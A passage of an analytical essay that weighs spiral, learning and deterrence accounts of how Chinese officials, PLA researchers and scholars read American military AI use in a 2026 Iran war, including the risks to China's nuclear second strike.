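Graham's evidence is about methods, not what Chinese leaders assumed about American intentions. The evidence from other sources that they already assumed the worst is thinner. Early in the war, a PLA media outlet posted a graphic headed "Five Lessons From U.S.-Israeli Strikes On Iran". Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that the PLA was using it to teach its own troops "the constant need to prepare for war and not to trust Americans". If she is right, the PLA used the war to illustrate a message it was already teaching.

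### What the Gulf War changed in China

The closest precedent is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in six weeks. Precision bombs, stealth aircraft and satellite guidance played a larger part in it than in any earlier war. In *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity*, Fravel (2018) uses speeches, memoirs and official biographies to trace how Chinese leaders responded.

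In December 1988, the PLA adopted a strategy for "local wars", meaning limited conflicts near its borders, but the strategy did not describe how China would fight them or what forces it would need. In early March 1991, days after the Gulf War ended, the party's Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, ordered the whole army to study the war. Liu Huaqing, one of the commission's senior officers, concluded that "our past considerations were correct, but a new situation has occurred".

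The first half of Liu's sentence could come from the articles Graham surveyed 35 years later, but the second half led to much larger changes. The commission decided that high technology was becoming decisive, that China's next war would probably resemble this one, and that China was badly unprepared for it. Jiang Zemin, the party leader, admitted in June 1991 that "we really do lag far behind in weapons and equipment".

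A new strategy still took almost two years. Fravel attributes the delay to a split in the party leadership after the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. He argues that the PLA can change its strategy only when the party is united enough to leave military affairs to its generals. For a while, political loyalty took priority, and investigators found that 111 officers had breached discipline, 21 of whom faced courts-martial. After the leadership agreed on economic reform in 1992, the generals held a symposium in early December and finished a report on New Year's Eve. On 13 January 1993, Jiang told the PLA to prepare for local wars under high-technology conditions.

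The PLA then rewrote its doctrine around joint operations, in which the services fight together, cut 700,000 troops in two rounds, and created a new department for weapons development. According to The National Interest's *The 1 Picture (And War) That Haunts China's Military Like No Other*, the missile force shifted its focus from nuclear deterrence to long-range precision strike.

The Gulf War shook Chinese leaders. Observers quoted by the South China Morning Post called it a "psychological nuclear attack" on China that exposed the PLA's backwardness and caused anxiety about national security. But the anxiety was mostly about Chinese weakness. When the leadership adopted the 1993 strategy, arguably the sharpest break with past practice since 1949, it considered China's regional security environment the "best ever". In Fravel's account, the war changed the leadership's estimate of how future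 wars would go, and he does not present it as revealing American plans for China.

Threats also mattered. Jiang named the prevention of "Taiwan independence" as the focus of military preparations, and the drafters had to decide, among other questions, whom China would fight. A government fears falling behind mainly when it has possible enemies in mind. Most likely, the PLA learned what to build from the Americans' methods and treated the work as urgent because it feared falling behind. There is much less evidence that the way the Americans fought made them look more hostile, as the spiral view requires.

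An earlier case shows more clearly that a state can learn about methods from a war without changing its view of a rival's motives. China already considered the Soviet Union hostile before the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, as Moscow had threatened it with dozens of divisions along the border since 1969. Yet China kept its old plan of luring an invader deep into the country. The 1973 war, in which China had no part, helped to persuade Chinese generals that Soviet tanks would move too fast for this plan to work. In 1980 they switched to holding fixed positions near the front.

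These precedents deserve some caution, because Fravel works largely from officially approved Chinese publications, and generals tend to present themselves as far-sighted in their memoirs. A foreign war's influence can also take more than a decade to appear, which makes it hard to separate from the influence of other wars. Kumar (2026), in *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026*, credits the 2003 Iraq war with pushing the PLA towards the joint regional commands it set up in 2015 and 2016. But Fravel traces the joint-operations goal behind those reforms to the 1993 strategy, and finds that the 2004 revision drew on the 1999 Kosovo war as well as Iraq.

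This makes it risky to infer much from the absence of a new Chinese strategy by the end of 2026. Xi Jinping has been purging the PLA's senior ranks for years, which could reflect either a split at the top or his firm control. Fravel's theory implies that a split could delay a formal response to the Iran war, as happened after the 1991 Gulf War, but that there need be no delay if Xi is firmly in control.

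### Learning while afraid

The main objection to the learning view is that a rival can learn from a system and fear it at the same time. An officer who studies Maven because he expects to face it in battle is doing both, and his article on target selection would read much the same if he were only learning.

The five lessons support this objection. One, "The Logic of Superior Firepower", is about capability. Another warns against "Blind Faith in Peace", which experts consulted by The Cipher Brief took as a reference to Iran's negotiations with the United States, which were still under way when the bombing began. So someone at the PLA's media centre did draw a conclusion about American good faith from the war.

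Defenders of the learning view can reply that the conclusion came from the timing of the attack, not from the software. None of the graphic's 27 words is about AI. The reply is good on that narrow point, but it does not support the claim that China had already assumed the worst. Orville Schell of the Asia Society and Joseph DeTrani, a former CIA official, both thought the attack had surprised Beijing. If they are right, Chinese leaders had not fully expected the United States to behave this way, and the war could have made them more suspicious. Both men are Americans guessing at Chinese reactions, so this evidence is weak too.

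Military journals are also weak evidence that nothing changed. Researchers at PLA academies write mainly about how to fight, so their silence on American motives does not show that they inferred none. They also have reason to find that a war has vindicated the programmes they work on. A writer would take some risk by arguing in the PLA's newspaper that the Iran war had discredited intelligentized warfare. Graham cautions that these publications do not prove any formal change in doctrine, forces or procurement.

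A rival can speed up its build-up without changing its ideas. A planner whose confidence that AI-assisted targeting works rises from 60 to 90 percent has no new idea, but has a much stronger case for a larger budget. Graham concludes that the Iran war strengthened Chinese researchers' case for continued investment. The learning view therefore predicts more Chinese military AI after the war, as the spiral view does, but for a different reason.

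### The case that a lead deters

Under the deterrence model, a build-up is tolerable if the other side decides not to attack. The American version appears in documents and speeches from January 2026, before the Iran war, in which the Pentagon uses its new name, the Department of War.

The AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January, published by the Department of War (2026), is a six-page memo ordering the military to become an "AI-first" force. Apart from its slogan that speed wins, it contains some very concrete orders:

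- The newest commercial models must reach the forces within 30 days of public release.
- A monthly board can waive any internal rule that slows adoption, unless a law requires it.
- Exercises that make no serious use of AI may lose funding.
- Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", so that a supplier cannot add limits of its own.

Seven flagship projects were due to give their first demonstrations within six months. One was on new ways of fighting with and against AI, and another was on AI agents for battle management.

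The memo is less clearly about deterrence than its reputation suggests. It describes military AI as a race five times and mentions deterrence once, in the entry for a project called Grant, which is supposed to replace "static postures and speculation" with "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Hegseth did not explain the phrase, which may mean varying American moves and measuring how a rival reacts. He never names China, and his main argument for speed is that moving slowly would lose the race.

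He made the connection to deterrence three days later, in a speech published as the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, where he said that new money and technology would make American forces "more ready to deter". He complained that the United States had been running "a peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries ran a wartime arms race. Those adversaries, he said, might have thought before this administration that they had broken American power. To show they were wrong, he cited a military that could reach Tehran or Caracas unseen, apparently meaning the bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the seizure of Maduro a few days before the speech.

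The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy*, issued on 23 January 2026, gives the fullest reasoning. Its policy towards China is deterrence by denial, which means convincing an opponent that an attack would fail rather than threatening to punish it afterwards. The United States would build this defence along the First Island Chain, the line of islands off China's coast that includes Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines. Hegseth wrote in the covering memo that enemies should never doubt America's resolve or ability to respond.

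Resolve and ability are different things, and a small calculation shows why a deterrent needs both. Suppose a government is considering an attack. It values success at 10, defeat at −20 and leaving things as they are at 0. Let *q* be the probability it gives to the United States fighting back, and *w* its own chance of winning if that happens. If the United States stays out, the attack succeeds. The expected value of attacking is then

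10(1 − *q*) + *q*[10*w* − 20(1 − *w*)].

| What the challenger believes | *q* | *w* | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any demonstration | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4 |
| American forces look stronger | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| American leaders look readier to fight | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.4 | −4.4 |

The numbers are invented. With these values, the challenger holds back only when it sees both changes. Impressive software can lower *w*, but it reveals little about *q*, which depends on what American leaders are willing to do.

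The 2026 campaigns suit the deterrence model well because the United States attacked two governments friendly to China within two months and used AI in both attacks. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argue in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) that the campaigns demonstrated an American advantage over a Chinese military whose AI ambitions are "clear but untested". Dan Blumenthal of the American Enterprise Institute expected Xi to see Trump as "a force to be reckoned with", according to The Cipher Brief. Shen Dingli, an international relations scholar in Shanghai, told the same outlet that the United States had turned out to be "a real tiger", not a paper one. Shen also wondered whether the Americans, having found Khamenei so easily, knew where all of China's leaders were.

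The claim that restraint invites challenges follows from the same calculation. A state that publicly gives up a useful weapon raises its opponent's chance of winning, and the gesture also lowers *q* if the opponent reads it as reluctance to fight. Pentagon leaders come close to saying this when they blame earlier administrations for letting adversaries grow stronger, but they offer no case in which a limit on military AI encouraged an attack.

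### When a lead does not last, or does not reassure

A lead that deters rivals may eventually spur them to catch up. The Gulf War is the obvious example. It was probably the most impressive display of American military technology since 1945, and it helped start the modernization that has made the PLA a "strategic threat" to the United States, as the South China Morning Post describes it. In the table, a challenger that restores its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6 finds attack just worthwhile again, even if it still believes the Americans would fight.

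AI may shorten the time a lead lasts. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can extract much of the reasoning ability of American models from the public versions, without breaking into Pentagon systems. They can do this through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Hegseth's order to field new commercial models within 30 days of release ties the military more closely to products that rivals can also query. A lead also has to be visible to deter rivals, which gives them a chance to study it. In a case Fravel mentions, Serbian forces in the Kosovo war showed that simple camouflage for tanks could blunt precision weapons.

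Hegseth gave the Pentagon's answer in his SpaceX speech. He conceded that rivals could distill American models, but said they could not reproduce two decades of combat data or the American culture of open research. A Chinese military researcher cited by Graham made a similar point about data, attributing the speed of American targeting in Iran to years of prior intelligence collection, without which the algorithms would have been of little use. But that data came largely from Iran and its neighbours, and might help less in a war around Taiwan.

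A better reply is that China was going to build anyway. If so, displaying the US lead did little harm and may have made China more cautious for years. This reply relies on the learning view's main claim, and it is reasonable but limited. It also commits the United States to staying ahead indefinitely, which is implicit in the AI strategy's description of a race "for the foreseeable future".

Critics also question whether the Iran war displayed the right kind of strength. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that by late November Iran was still striking American forces in the region and few tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) counts the war as another failure of strategic air power, even with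 help from AI. Kumar writes that Beijing noticed other weaknesses, including a sharp fall in fighter availability after the second week and the need to move American air defences from South Korea. He also reports that nearly 80 SM-3 interceptors, about a year's production, were used in 12 days.

Supporters of deterrence can answer that forcing a government to give in is much harder than stopping an invasion fleet, so failure at the first does not show that the second would fail. But Chinese air defences would cover a fleet crossing to Taiwan, and the defenders would need the same kinds of munitions that the Iran war consumed. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that American targeting is excellent but that American forces would run out of munitions.

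The most serious difficulty is that a threat deters only if the challenger expects to be left alone when it does not attack. The calculation gave peace a value of 0. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States might attack them anyway, peace would be worth less, say −5. An attack worth −4.4 would then be the better choice, even if American forces looked as strong and determined as before. The United States bombed Iran in the middle of negotiations, which could lead Chinese leaders to expect an attack regardless of what they do.

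The National Defense Strategy was evidently meant to provide such reassurance. It stated that the goal was not to dominate, strangle or humiliate China, and it promised wider contacts between the two militaries. Bloomberg Government's *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China* (2026) noted a softer tone than in earlier years. Yet Chinese readers also had a conflicting message from the same department. Two weeks earlier, Hegseth had ordered it to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance", and the Department of War's press release was titled *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*.

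Even a statement meant to deter can sound like a threat. In August Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the aim was to use AI for deterrence by winning a battle before it began. Aleshin (2026) quoted him on Russian state television's website in *В Пентагоне уверены, что с помощью ИИ США сможет выиграть битвы*. Sputnik's *五角大楼：AI或助美军实现“未战先胜”* (2026) reported the remarks to Chinese readers under a headline about winning before fighting. Michael probably meant that nobody would dare to start a battle, but a nervous reader could think he meant disabling an enemy first.

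### Four questions that divide the views

The spiral, learning and deterrence views all accept that China watched the Iran war closely, and all are compatible with some increase in Chinese military AI. They differ on four questions.

| | Spiral view | Learning view | Deterrence view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do observers infer motive from battlefield AI use? | Yes, and they tend to infer hostility | Hardly, since they study the method and already assume hostility | They mainly infer strength and readiness to fight |
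| Does that inference change what they build? | Yes, fear adds to the build-up | No, they build what the war showed to be useful | Less than it changes their willingness to attack |
| Do unofficial talks correct the inference? | They can, because much of it is mistaken | There is little to correct | They can convey firmness, but cannot remove ambition |
| Can other states believe a promise of restraint? | Yes, if keeping it is costly enough | Only if they can check it | Perhaps, but a believed promise may invite a challenge |

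Many analysts mix these positions. Stokes and Remler, for instance, are confident in the American lead and also support talks on military AI, which they think can strengthen deterrence by letting Washington tell Beijing how it would respond to particular acts.

A larger Chinese programme would not by itself settle the second question. Its timing, the types of weapons and any sign that planners acted on a changed opinion of the United States would be better evidence. The third question depends on the first. If Chinese observers inferred nothing about American motives from American AI, unofficial talks would have no such misreading to correct, though they may still help prevent accidents.

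## What Chinese and other foreign sources say about American AI use in war

Chinese officials, officers and scholars published a good deal about American military AI in 2026, mostly about how the United States uses it. Fewer claims concerned American motives. Most of those came from ministries, which based them less on the use of AI than on whom the United States had attacked or might attack next. Writing on nuclear weapons comes closest to connecting American methods with motives, because some Chinese researchers fear that American AI could find and destroy the missiles China would need to retaliate.

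### Who speaks for whom

Ministry spokespeople speak for the Chinese government, but mainly to foreigners. PLA Daily is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, so its commentaries carry weight, though they are not orders. The Academy of Military Science is the PLA's leading research institute and helps draft doctrine. Its researchers, like those at the PLA's universities, publish under their own names. University advisers and think-tank scholars may brief officials, but officials don't have to agree with them.

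| Who and when (2026) | On American motives | On method and risk |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry, 3 March | Washington makes technology companies serve its political and military aims | Nothing |
| Defence ministry, 11 March | Opposes using a lead in AI for dominance or against other countries' sovereignty | People may lose control of the technology |
| Disarmament ambassador, 15 June | Nothing | Military AI is here to stay, and people must control the weapons |
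| PLA Daily commentary, April | Nothing reported | AI showed its value, and the PLA should adopt it faster |
| Military researchers, April | Nothing reported | Kill webs, fresh data and years of intelligence work |
| Advisers and think tanks, from March | Some criticism, mostly of consequences | Commercial data centres matter in war, and American forces have limits |

The division reflects the writers' jobs at least as much as their beliefs, because spokespeople are employed to assign blame and academy researchers to explain how to fight.

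### What the ministries said

On 3 March, the fourth day of the war, a television reporter asked China's foreign ministry about reports that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to help it scout China's power grids and other networks for weaknesses. In the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), spokesperson Mao Ning replied that the US government asks major technology companies to "directly serve" its geopolitical, political and military ends. No other official Chinese text from these months describes American motives so plainly, but Mao was responding to a reported plan against China, not to the bombing of Iran. She added that the United States had been breaking into Chinese infrastructure "even before the development of AI".

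Jiang Bin's statement for the defence ministry followed on 11 March. Xinhua reported that he was asked about the Pentagon's demands on American AI companies and its extensive use of AI against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang objected to unrestricted military use of AI, using it to violate other countries' sovereignty, letting it influence war decisions too much, and letting algorithms decide who lives and who dies. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* (2026) quotes his warning that the dystopia of the American film *The Terminator* "could one day come true".

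Only the sovereignty objection concerns American intentions. The other three objections, and the film reference, concern a military losing control of its own software, which would be dangerous even if the United States had no hostile intentions toward China. Foreign coverage made the statement sound more sensational than Beijing's own English-language report did. Dawn's *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI* (2026) opens with the "Terminator-like" future, while Xinhua's report omits the film and puts human control in its headline.

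The tone was calmer by June, when Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting that military use of AI had become an irreversible trend and that all weapon systems should stay under human control, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

If Chinese officials believe this, they should learn little about American aims from American use of AI, because they would expect a defensive state to use it too. Jiang's statement implies a stricter test, since he treated particular ways of using AI as signs of a bad actor. A diplomat also has an obvious reason to call a trend irreversible when his own country's military is following it.

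### Lessons in the military press

PLA Daily published the most enthusiastic text, a commentary that appeared in late April, apparently on the 23rd. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, a South China Morning Post article, that the commentary described the Iran campaign as the first in which a military had used AI in the whole cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to identifying targets, planning and assessing the results. It called a rapid shift to AI in combat "inevitable" and necessary for the PLA to gain an advantage. Nothing in Liu's account suggests that the commentary discussed why the United States had fought the war.

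The commentary pointed to existing software for "active early warning", which tracks an enemy in real time and predicts its intentions. If PLA commanders came to rely on such software, their judgement of what American forces were planning would depend partly on its predictions, and its mistakes would look to them like any other assessment.

*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) retells a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces quickly prepared to intercept it by force. The incident is closer to the accident Xiao Qian warned about than anything in Xiao's articles, although here the error misled the side using the software.

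Researchers at the PLA's academies went into more detail. English-language readers know their articles mainly through Graham's survey in Breaking Defense. Graham found that the war had reinforced ideas the researchers already held. Xu Fangming of the Academy of Military Science argued in PLA Daily on 13 April that the war had sped up a shift from "human-led linear killing" to networked kill webs that use AI. A day earlier, his colleagues Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei had described the war as a contest between systems. They recommended "systems guerrilla warfare", which meant spreading out command, attacking the points that hold an enemy's network together, and wearing the enemy down with cheap weapons.

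Authors at the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA's main technical university, wrote specifically about Maven, discussing combining intelligence, ranking targets, planning routes, autonomous attacks, and teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. They saw a role for AI at every stage of the kill web. Graham's summary does not make clear whether they thought Maven could already carry out autonomous attacks or were describing what might come next.

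Kuang Lasheng, also of the Academy of Military Science, credited American targeting speed to years of earlier intelligence work, including human sources, technical collection, the mapping of people's daily routines, and rehearsals. He also warned against relying on outdated information. The school at Minab is an obvious example of that risk, though he may not have had it in mind.

A suspicious reader could easily move from Kuang's argument about American methods to a conclusion about American intent. If the strikes on Iran depended on years of surveillance, American reconnaissance around China today could be the first stage of preparing for similar strikes. Graham does not report any Chinese researcher drawing this conclusion in print, though one might well do so in a classified assessment.

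The war also changed what some of these authors consider a target. Zhao Lei and Liu Ning of the PLA's National Defence University listed data centres alongside ports, pipelines and airfields as places whose loss would weaken a military. In May a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, made a similar argument about commercial cloud computing. Both sources discuss how to fight a country that relies on AI, and that country's motives hardly matter to that question.

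### Advisers and think tanks

Civilian scholars said more about the consequences of American behaviour than about the reasons for it. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai told China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, that rushing AI into lethal weapons could set off a global arms race (Yang, 2026, *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*). He also thought current language models were too unpredictable for use in such weapons. His warning about an arms race resembles the spiral view, but a race can start without anyone believing that the other side is hostile.

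The fullest Chinese newspaper account is *从俄乌冲突到美以伊战火* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in mid-March by Global Times, a nationalist paper owned by the Communist Party's People's Daily. In it, the military commentator Zhang Junshe said that between the Ukraine and Iran wars AI had gone from a supporting role to a central one, and from passive to autonomous. Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank, warned that the US military could turn data in Western commercial clouds into targeting information. He recommended that China build cloud infrastructure under its own control and keep its data at home.

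Most of the facts in the article came from American and British sources, including the Washington Post, NBC, Time, a Georgetown researcher and a RUSI analyst. Chen and Li repeated NBC's report that Claude mainly helped analysts sort intelligence and did not directly recommend targets. They then wrote that US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets "with AI assistance" in the first 24 hours, or 42 an hour. They cited experts, including the RUSI analyst, who inferred from this pace that target selection was largely automatic. Chinese readers can thus receive exaggerated Western figures, which Western analysts can later treat as evidence of how China sees the war.

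Other Chinese scholars work directly from Pentagon documents. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) examines a 1 May statement in which the Department of War announced that eight companies would put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The article also gives the networks' security levels and the department's stated wish to avoid depending on one supplier. The Chinese government can therefore draw on scholars' close reading of US documents instead of relying on headlines.

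A lot of Chinese commentary on the Iran war is barely about AI and stresses American weakness. Yang Zi of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore summarises commentary from the news agency Xinhua, the party journal Qiushi and researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in RSIS's *150 Days of Iran War* (2026). These sources focused on President Trump's erratic leadership, the cost of American interceptors, the effect of drones on air defences, and allies whom Washington had neither consulted nor protected. Yang concluded that the seizure of Maduro had raised the American military's reputation but the Iran war had then damaged it, and that this damage could make Beijing more confident about testing American commitments.

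This evidence counts against the deterrence view, at least in its simple form. Chinese writers were impressed by the targeting but not by its results, and someone with both opinions may want the software without much fearing the United States. But Chinese authors can criticise American leadership at no risk to themselves, so the volume of such criticism is a poor measure of how confident China's leaders are.

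### An anxiety older than the war

Chinese writers worried about American military AI long before the Iran campaign. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese journal articles published between 1988 and 2022. The earliest, on software to support military decisions, urged China to "have some sense of urgency" because the Americans were ahead. Few others appeared until about 2015, but the number then rose quickly after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to keep its military lead through new technology, and after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the world's best Go players.

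Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, and they name it more often than all other countries combined. They present it as a rival, a standard for measuring China and a model to imitate. Wang Li, of a state-owned electronics company, wrote in 2017 that the leading military powers wanted to widen their lead over potential opponents, and that a backward country falls under the control of others. Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University argued in 2016 that a country that missed the shift to AI might never catch up, because war might not give it enough time.

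Wang's claim about American motives was mild. He thought the United States wanted to stay ahead, which its own officials say openly. He and Hu were both alarmed without having seen AI in combat, so similar alarm in 2026 is weak evidence that the Iran war caused it. The war could still have made the old fear more credible.

### Why finding mobile launchers matters so much

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. China depends heavily on this capability because it promises never to use nuclear weapons first. A November 2025 white paper repeated that promise and said that China would keep its nuclear capabilities "at the minimum level required for national security", Liang (2026) reported in Arms Control Today. A country that keeps few weapons and waits for the other side to fire has to be sure that enough of its weapons would survive.

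China keeps part of its missile force on trucks that can move and hide. An attacker who spots one has to hit it before it has gone far. Suppose the truck drives at 40 kilometres an hour, the attacker takes 20 minutes to analyse an image and decide, and its missile takes 25 minutes to arrive. When the missile arrives, the truck could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where it was spotted, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If AI cuts the analysis and decision to 90 seconds, the area shrinks to about 980 square kilometres, still far more than one warhead can cover.

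AI would help the attacker more by tracking the truck continuously and steering a weapon towards it while the weapon is in flight. If the last correction came two minutes before impact, the search area would be only about 6 square kilometres. These figures are invented, and they exaggerate the search area because launchers mostly keep to roads. But they show that, besides making fast decisions, the attacker needs satellites, radars or drones that keep watching, and software that can process the images as they arrive.

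The attacker does not have to find every launcher either. Suppose there are 100 and each has the same, independent chance of surviving.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | Practically zero |
| 90% | 10 | About 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | About 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | About 37% |

At 95 percent, some retaliation is almost certain, but perhaps from only five missiles, which an attacker with missile defences might hope to shoot down. The launchers' chances of survival are also probably not independent of each other. When the same software does all the searching, a good disguise could save every launcher, or a technical breakthrough could expose them all.

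Chinese planners cannot observe how often American forces would succeed in finding China's mobile missile launchers, and they have to guarantee retaliation even if the success rate is high. For this purpose they need to judge whether Washington could attack, regardless of whether it wants to, which is why capability and intent are so hard to separate here. Searching for mobile launchers is also an ordinary task in conventional war. Iran, for example, fires missiles from trucks too. Software that helped find Iran's launchers might help find China's, whatever its makers intended, though China's air defences would make the search harder.

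### More than 100 Chinese studies on nuclear risk

In the New York Times of 23 November 2026, Chris Buckley, the paper's chief China correspondent, reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies (summarised in Stanciuc 2026, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). The Chinese researchers feared that AI would help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. Two of them, at the Academy of Military Science, wrote that the United States could cut the time it takes to make nuclear decisions from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

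That sentence is a forecast about how quickly Americans might decide. Later retellings turned it into a limit on how much time everyone else would have. Ibrahim (2026), in *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر*, an article for the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, wrote that it would cut the time available for decisions in any nuclear crisis. A faster American decision would let the United States act on a brief sighting and might leave China less time to notice preparations. It would not shorten the missile's flight time, so China would still have roughly that long to respond.

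Ibrahim also writes that if Chinese leaders believed the threat, they could either accept the risk of losing their arsenal or adopt launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report an incoming attack, before their missiles are hit. Launch on warning makes a false alarm far more dangerous. According to Ibrahim, two Chinese military institutes warned in a study published this year that algorithms could amplify false or misleading data in a crisis and lead commanders into disastrous decisions. So some Chinese military researchers worry about AI in their own command system as well as in the American one.

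Some Chinese analysts feared losing the nuclear deterrent to better sensors and weapons long before the Iran war, which gave them a large new example. In 2018 Zhang Yan of the National Defence University wrote that conventional precision weapons could threaten a country's nuclear forces, according to an article from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. Another Chinese analyst cited in the article thought that the growing American ability to find and attack missiles was weakening mutual vulnerability, the condition in which each side can still destroy the other and so neither dares to attack first.

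Other Chinese scholars have disagreed. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (Jia and Wang, 2020), Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University concluded that AI would make conventional forces more effective without upsetting the stability that nuclear deterrence provides. They also expected it to help preserve the fragile balance between the great powers by strengthening conventional deterrence. They wrote before language models entered military use, and their description of AI as a tool that processes data by explicit rules is now outdated. The disagreement remains because nobody outside the American and Chinese governments knows how well any system finds Chinese launchers.

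The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Promotes Iranian Coverage and Showcases Advanced Weapon Systems* reports that Chinese state television interviewed Qian Qihu, a professor at the PLA's Army Engineering University, after the June 2025 American strikes on Iran's underground nuclear sites. The broadcaster said his team had developed a system to protect China's own underground nuclear facilities from weapons like those the Americans had just used. Someone in Beijing evidently wanted viewers to connect the attack on Iran with the safety of China's nuclear forces. Yet the programme also offered reassurance that China had a defence.

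Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese sources to argue that since the 1960s leaders have sized and shaped the nuclear force according to who they judged China's main adversary to be. If he is right, leaders first decide whom they fear and then ask what that country can do. American AI would worry them because they already regard the United States as the main adversary, and the same software might hardly trouble them if a friendly country had it. This fits the learning view's claim that suspicion came first. It also means that a technical advance can greatly alarm Chinese leaders without changing their view of American intentions.

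Outsiders have similar trouble reading China. In July 2026 China test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine. Stanciuc mentions it among China's efforts to spread out its forces so that they survive an attack. Yang Zi thought it could be a probe of American alliances, because the missile landed in the South Pacific during a large US-led naval exercise. The launch could have served both purposes, so on its own it reveals little about China's intentions. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, argues that widening gaps in perception increasingly shape the nuclear relationship, more than deliberate design does.

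### Russia and Iran

The Russian evidence is too thin to test any of the views. RuNews24's *90 секунд на апокалипсис* ("90 seconds to the apocalypse", 2026) is a news site's article about the supposed American threat to China's ability to retaliate, published a day after the New York Times review. The remarks by Emil Michael that Russian state media carried in August were also an American's words in translation. Neither shows what Russian officers thought of Maven. Articles in the general staff's journal would be better evidence.

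Iran's view of American military AI is easier to infer from what it attacked. Amazon said that Iranian drones had hit three of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guard wanted to find out what part the centres played in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The Guard then published a list of further targets, including offices and data centres of Google, Microsoft and Palantir. This account is second-hand, from Chen and Li's article in Global Times, which cites Iranian television and Al Jazeera.

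The stated purpose also served as an excuse for attacking civilian property. Even so, Iran treated American commercial computing as part of the war effort, and within weeks the Chinese military researchers in Graham's survey were writing about data centres as targets. The Iranian case can't show whether battlefield AI reveals intent, because an air strike had just killed Iran's supreme leader and its government already knew the attacker was hostile.

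### How far to trust these texts

Some of the Chinese material is propaganda written to influence foreigners. Yun Sun took the PLA's "five lessons" graphic as instruction for Chinese troops, for example, but the military's press account posted it in Chinese and English on X, which China blocks at home, according to Torre News' *China lists five lessons from US-Israeli war on Iran* (2026). At least part of the intended audience was therefore abroad. *How China sees the Iran War* finds a similar split in the wider debate. State messages present China as restrained and the United States as destabilising, while nationalist discussion inside China puts more weight on self-reliance, hard power and preparing for conflict. The domestic discussion is probably the better guide to what officers are thinking, though censors shape that too.

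Relying on summaries and translations is a separate problem. Graham compresses whole articles into a sentence or two, and the 90-second claim shows how quickly a meaning can change between languages. Advisers also emphasise different things to different audiences. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the New York Times that the nuclear risks weighed heavily in Beijing. His chapter in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a collection that his centre published in June, discusses how the two countries could enlarge the "cake" of AI cooperation. He may well believe both things, but each text on its own would give a reader a very different idea of his views.

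Researchers' search terms also tend to shape what they find. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* selected articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, which favours enthusiasts, as its authors acknowledge. Buckley's review covers far more texts than most, but a count of more than 100 studies does not show what share of Chinese strategists agree with them, or whether any senior leader has read them. Officers who think AI is overrated may be missing from this literature because they write about other subjects.

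Alarm is also useful to the people who express it. A Chinese military engineer who writes that the Americans are pulling ahead is also arguing for his own laboratory's budget. An army research fund supported the most-cited of the 140 articles, which was on the military potential of AlphaGo. American analysts who specialise in Chinese threats also benefit from finding Chinese texts that sound threatening or afraid, and newspapers prefer generals who sound frightened.

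Texts therefore deserve the most weight when their authors argue against what their employers would like to hear. In one of the few cautious articles among the 140, Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that building military theory on an inflated idea of AI would harm the PLA's modernization and could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". The two institutes that warned this year about algorithms amplifying bad data also had little to gain from saying so. Both warnings are about what AI could do to China's own forces, and neither depends on a view of American intentions.

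## Whether these perceptions change what states build

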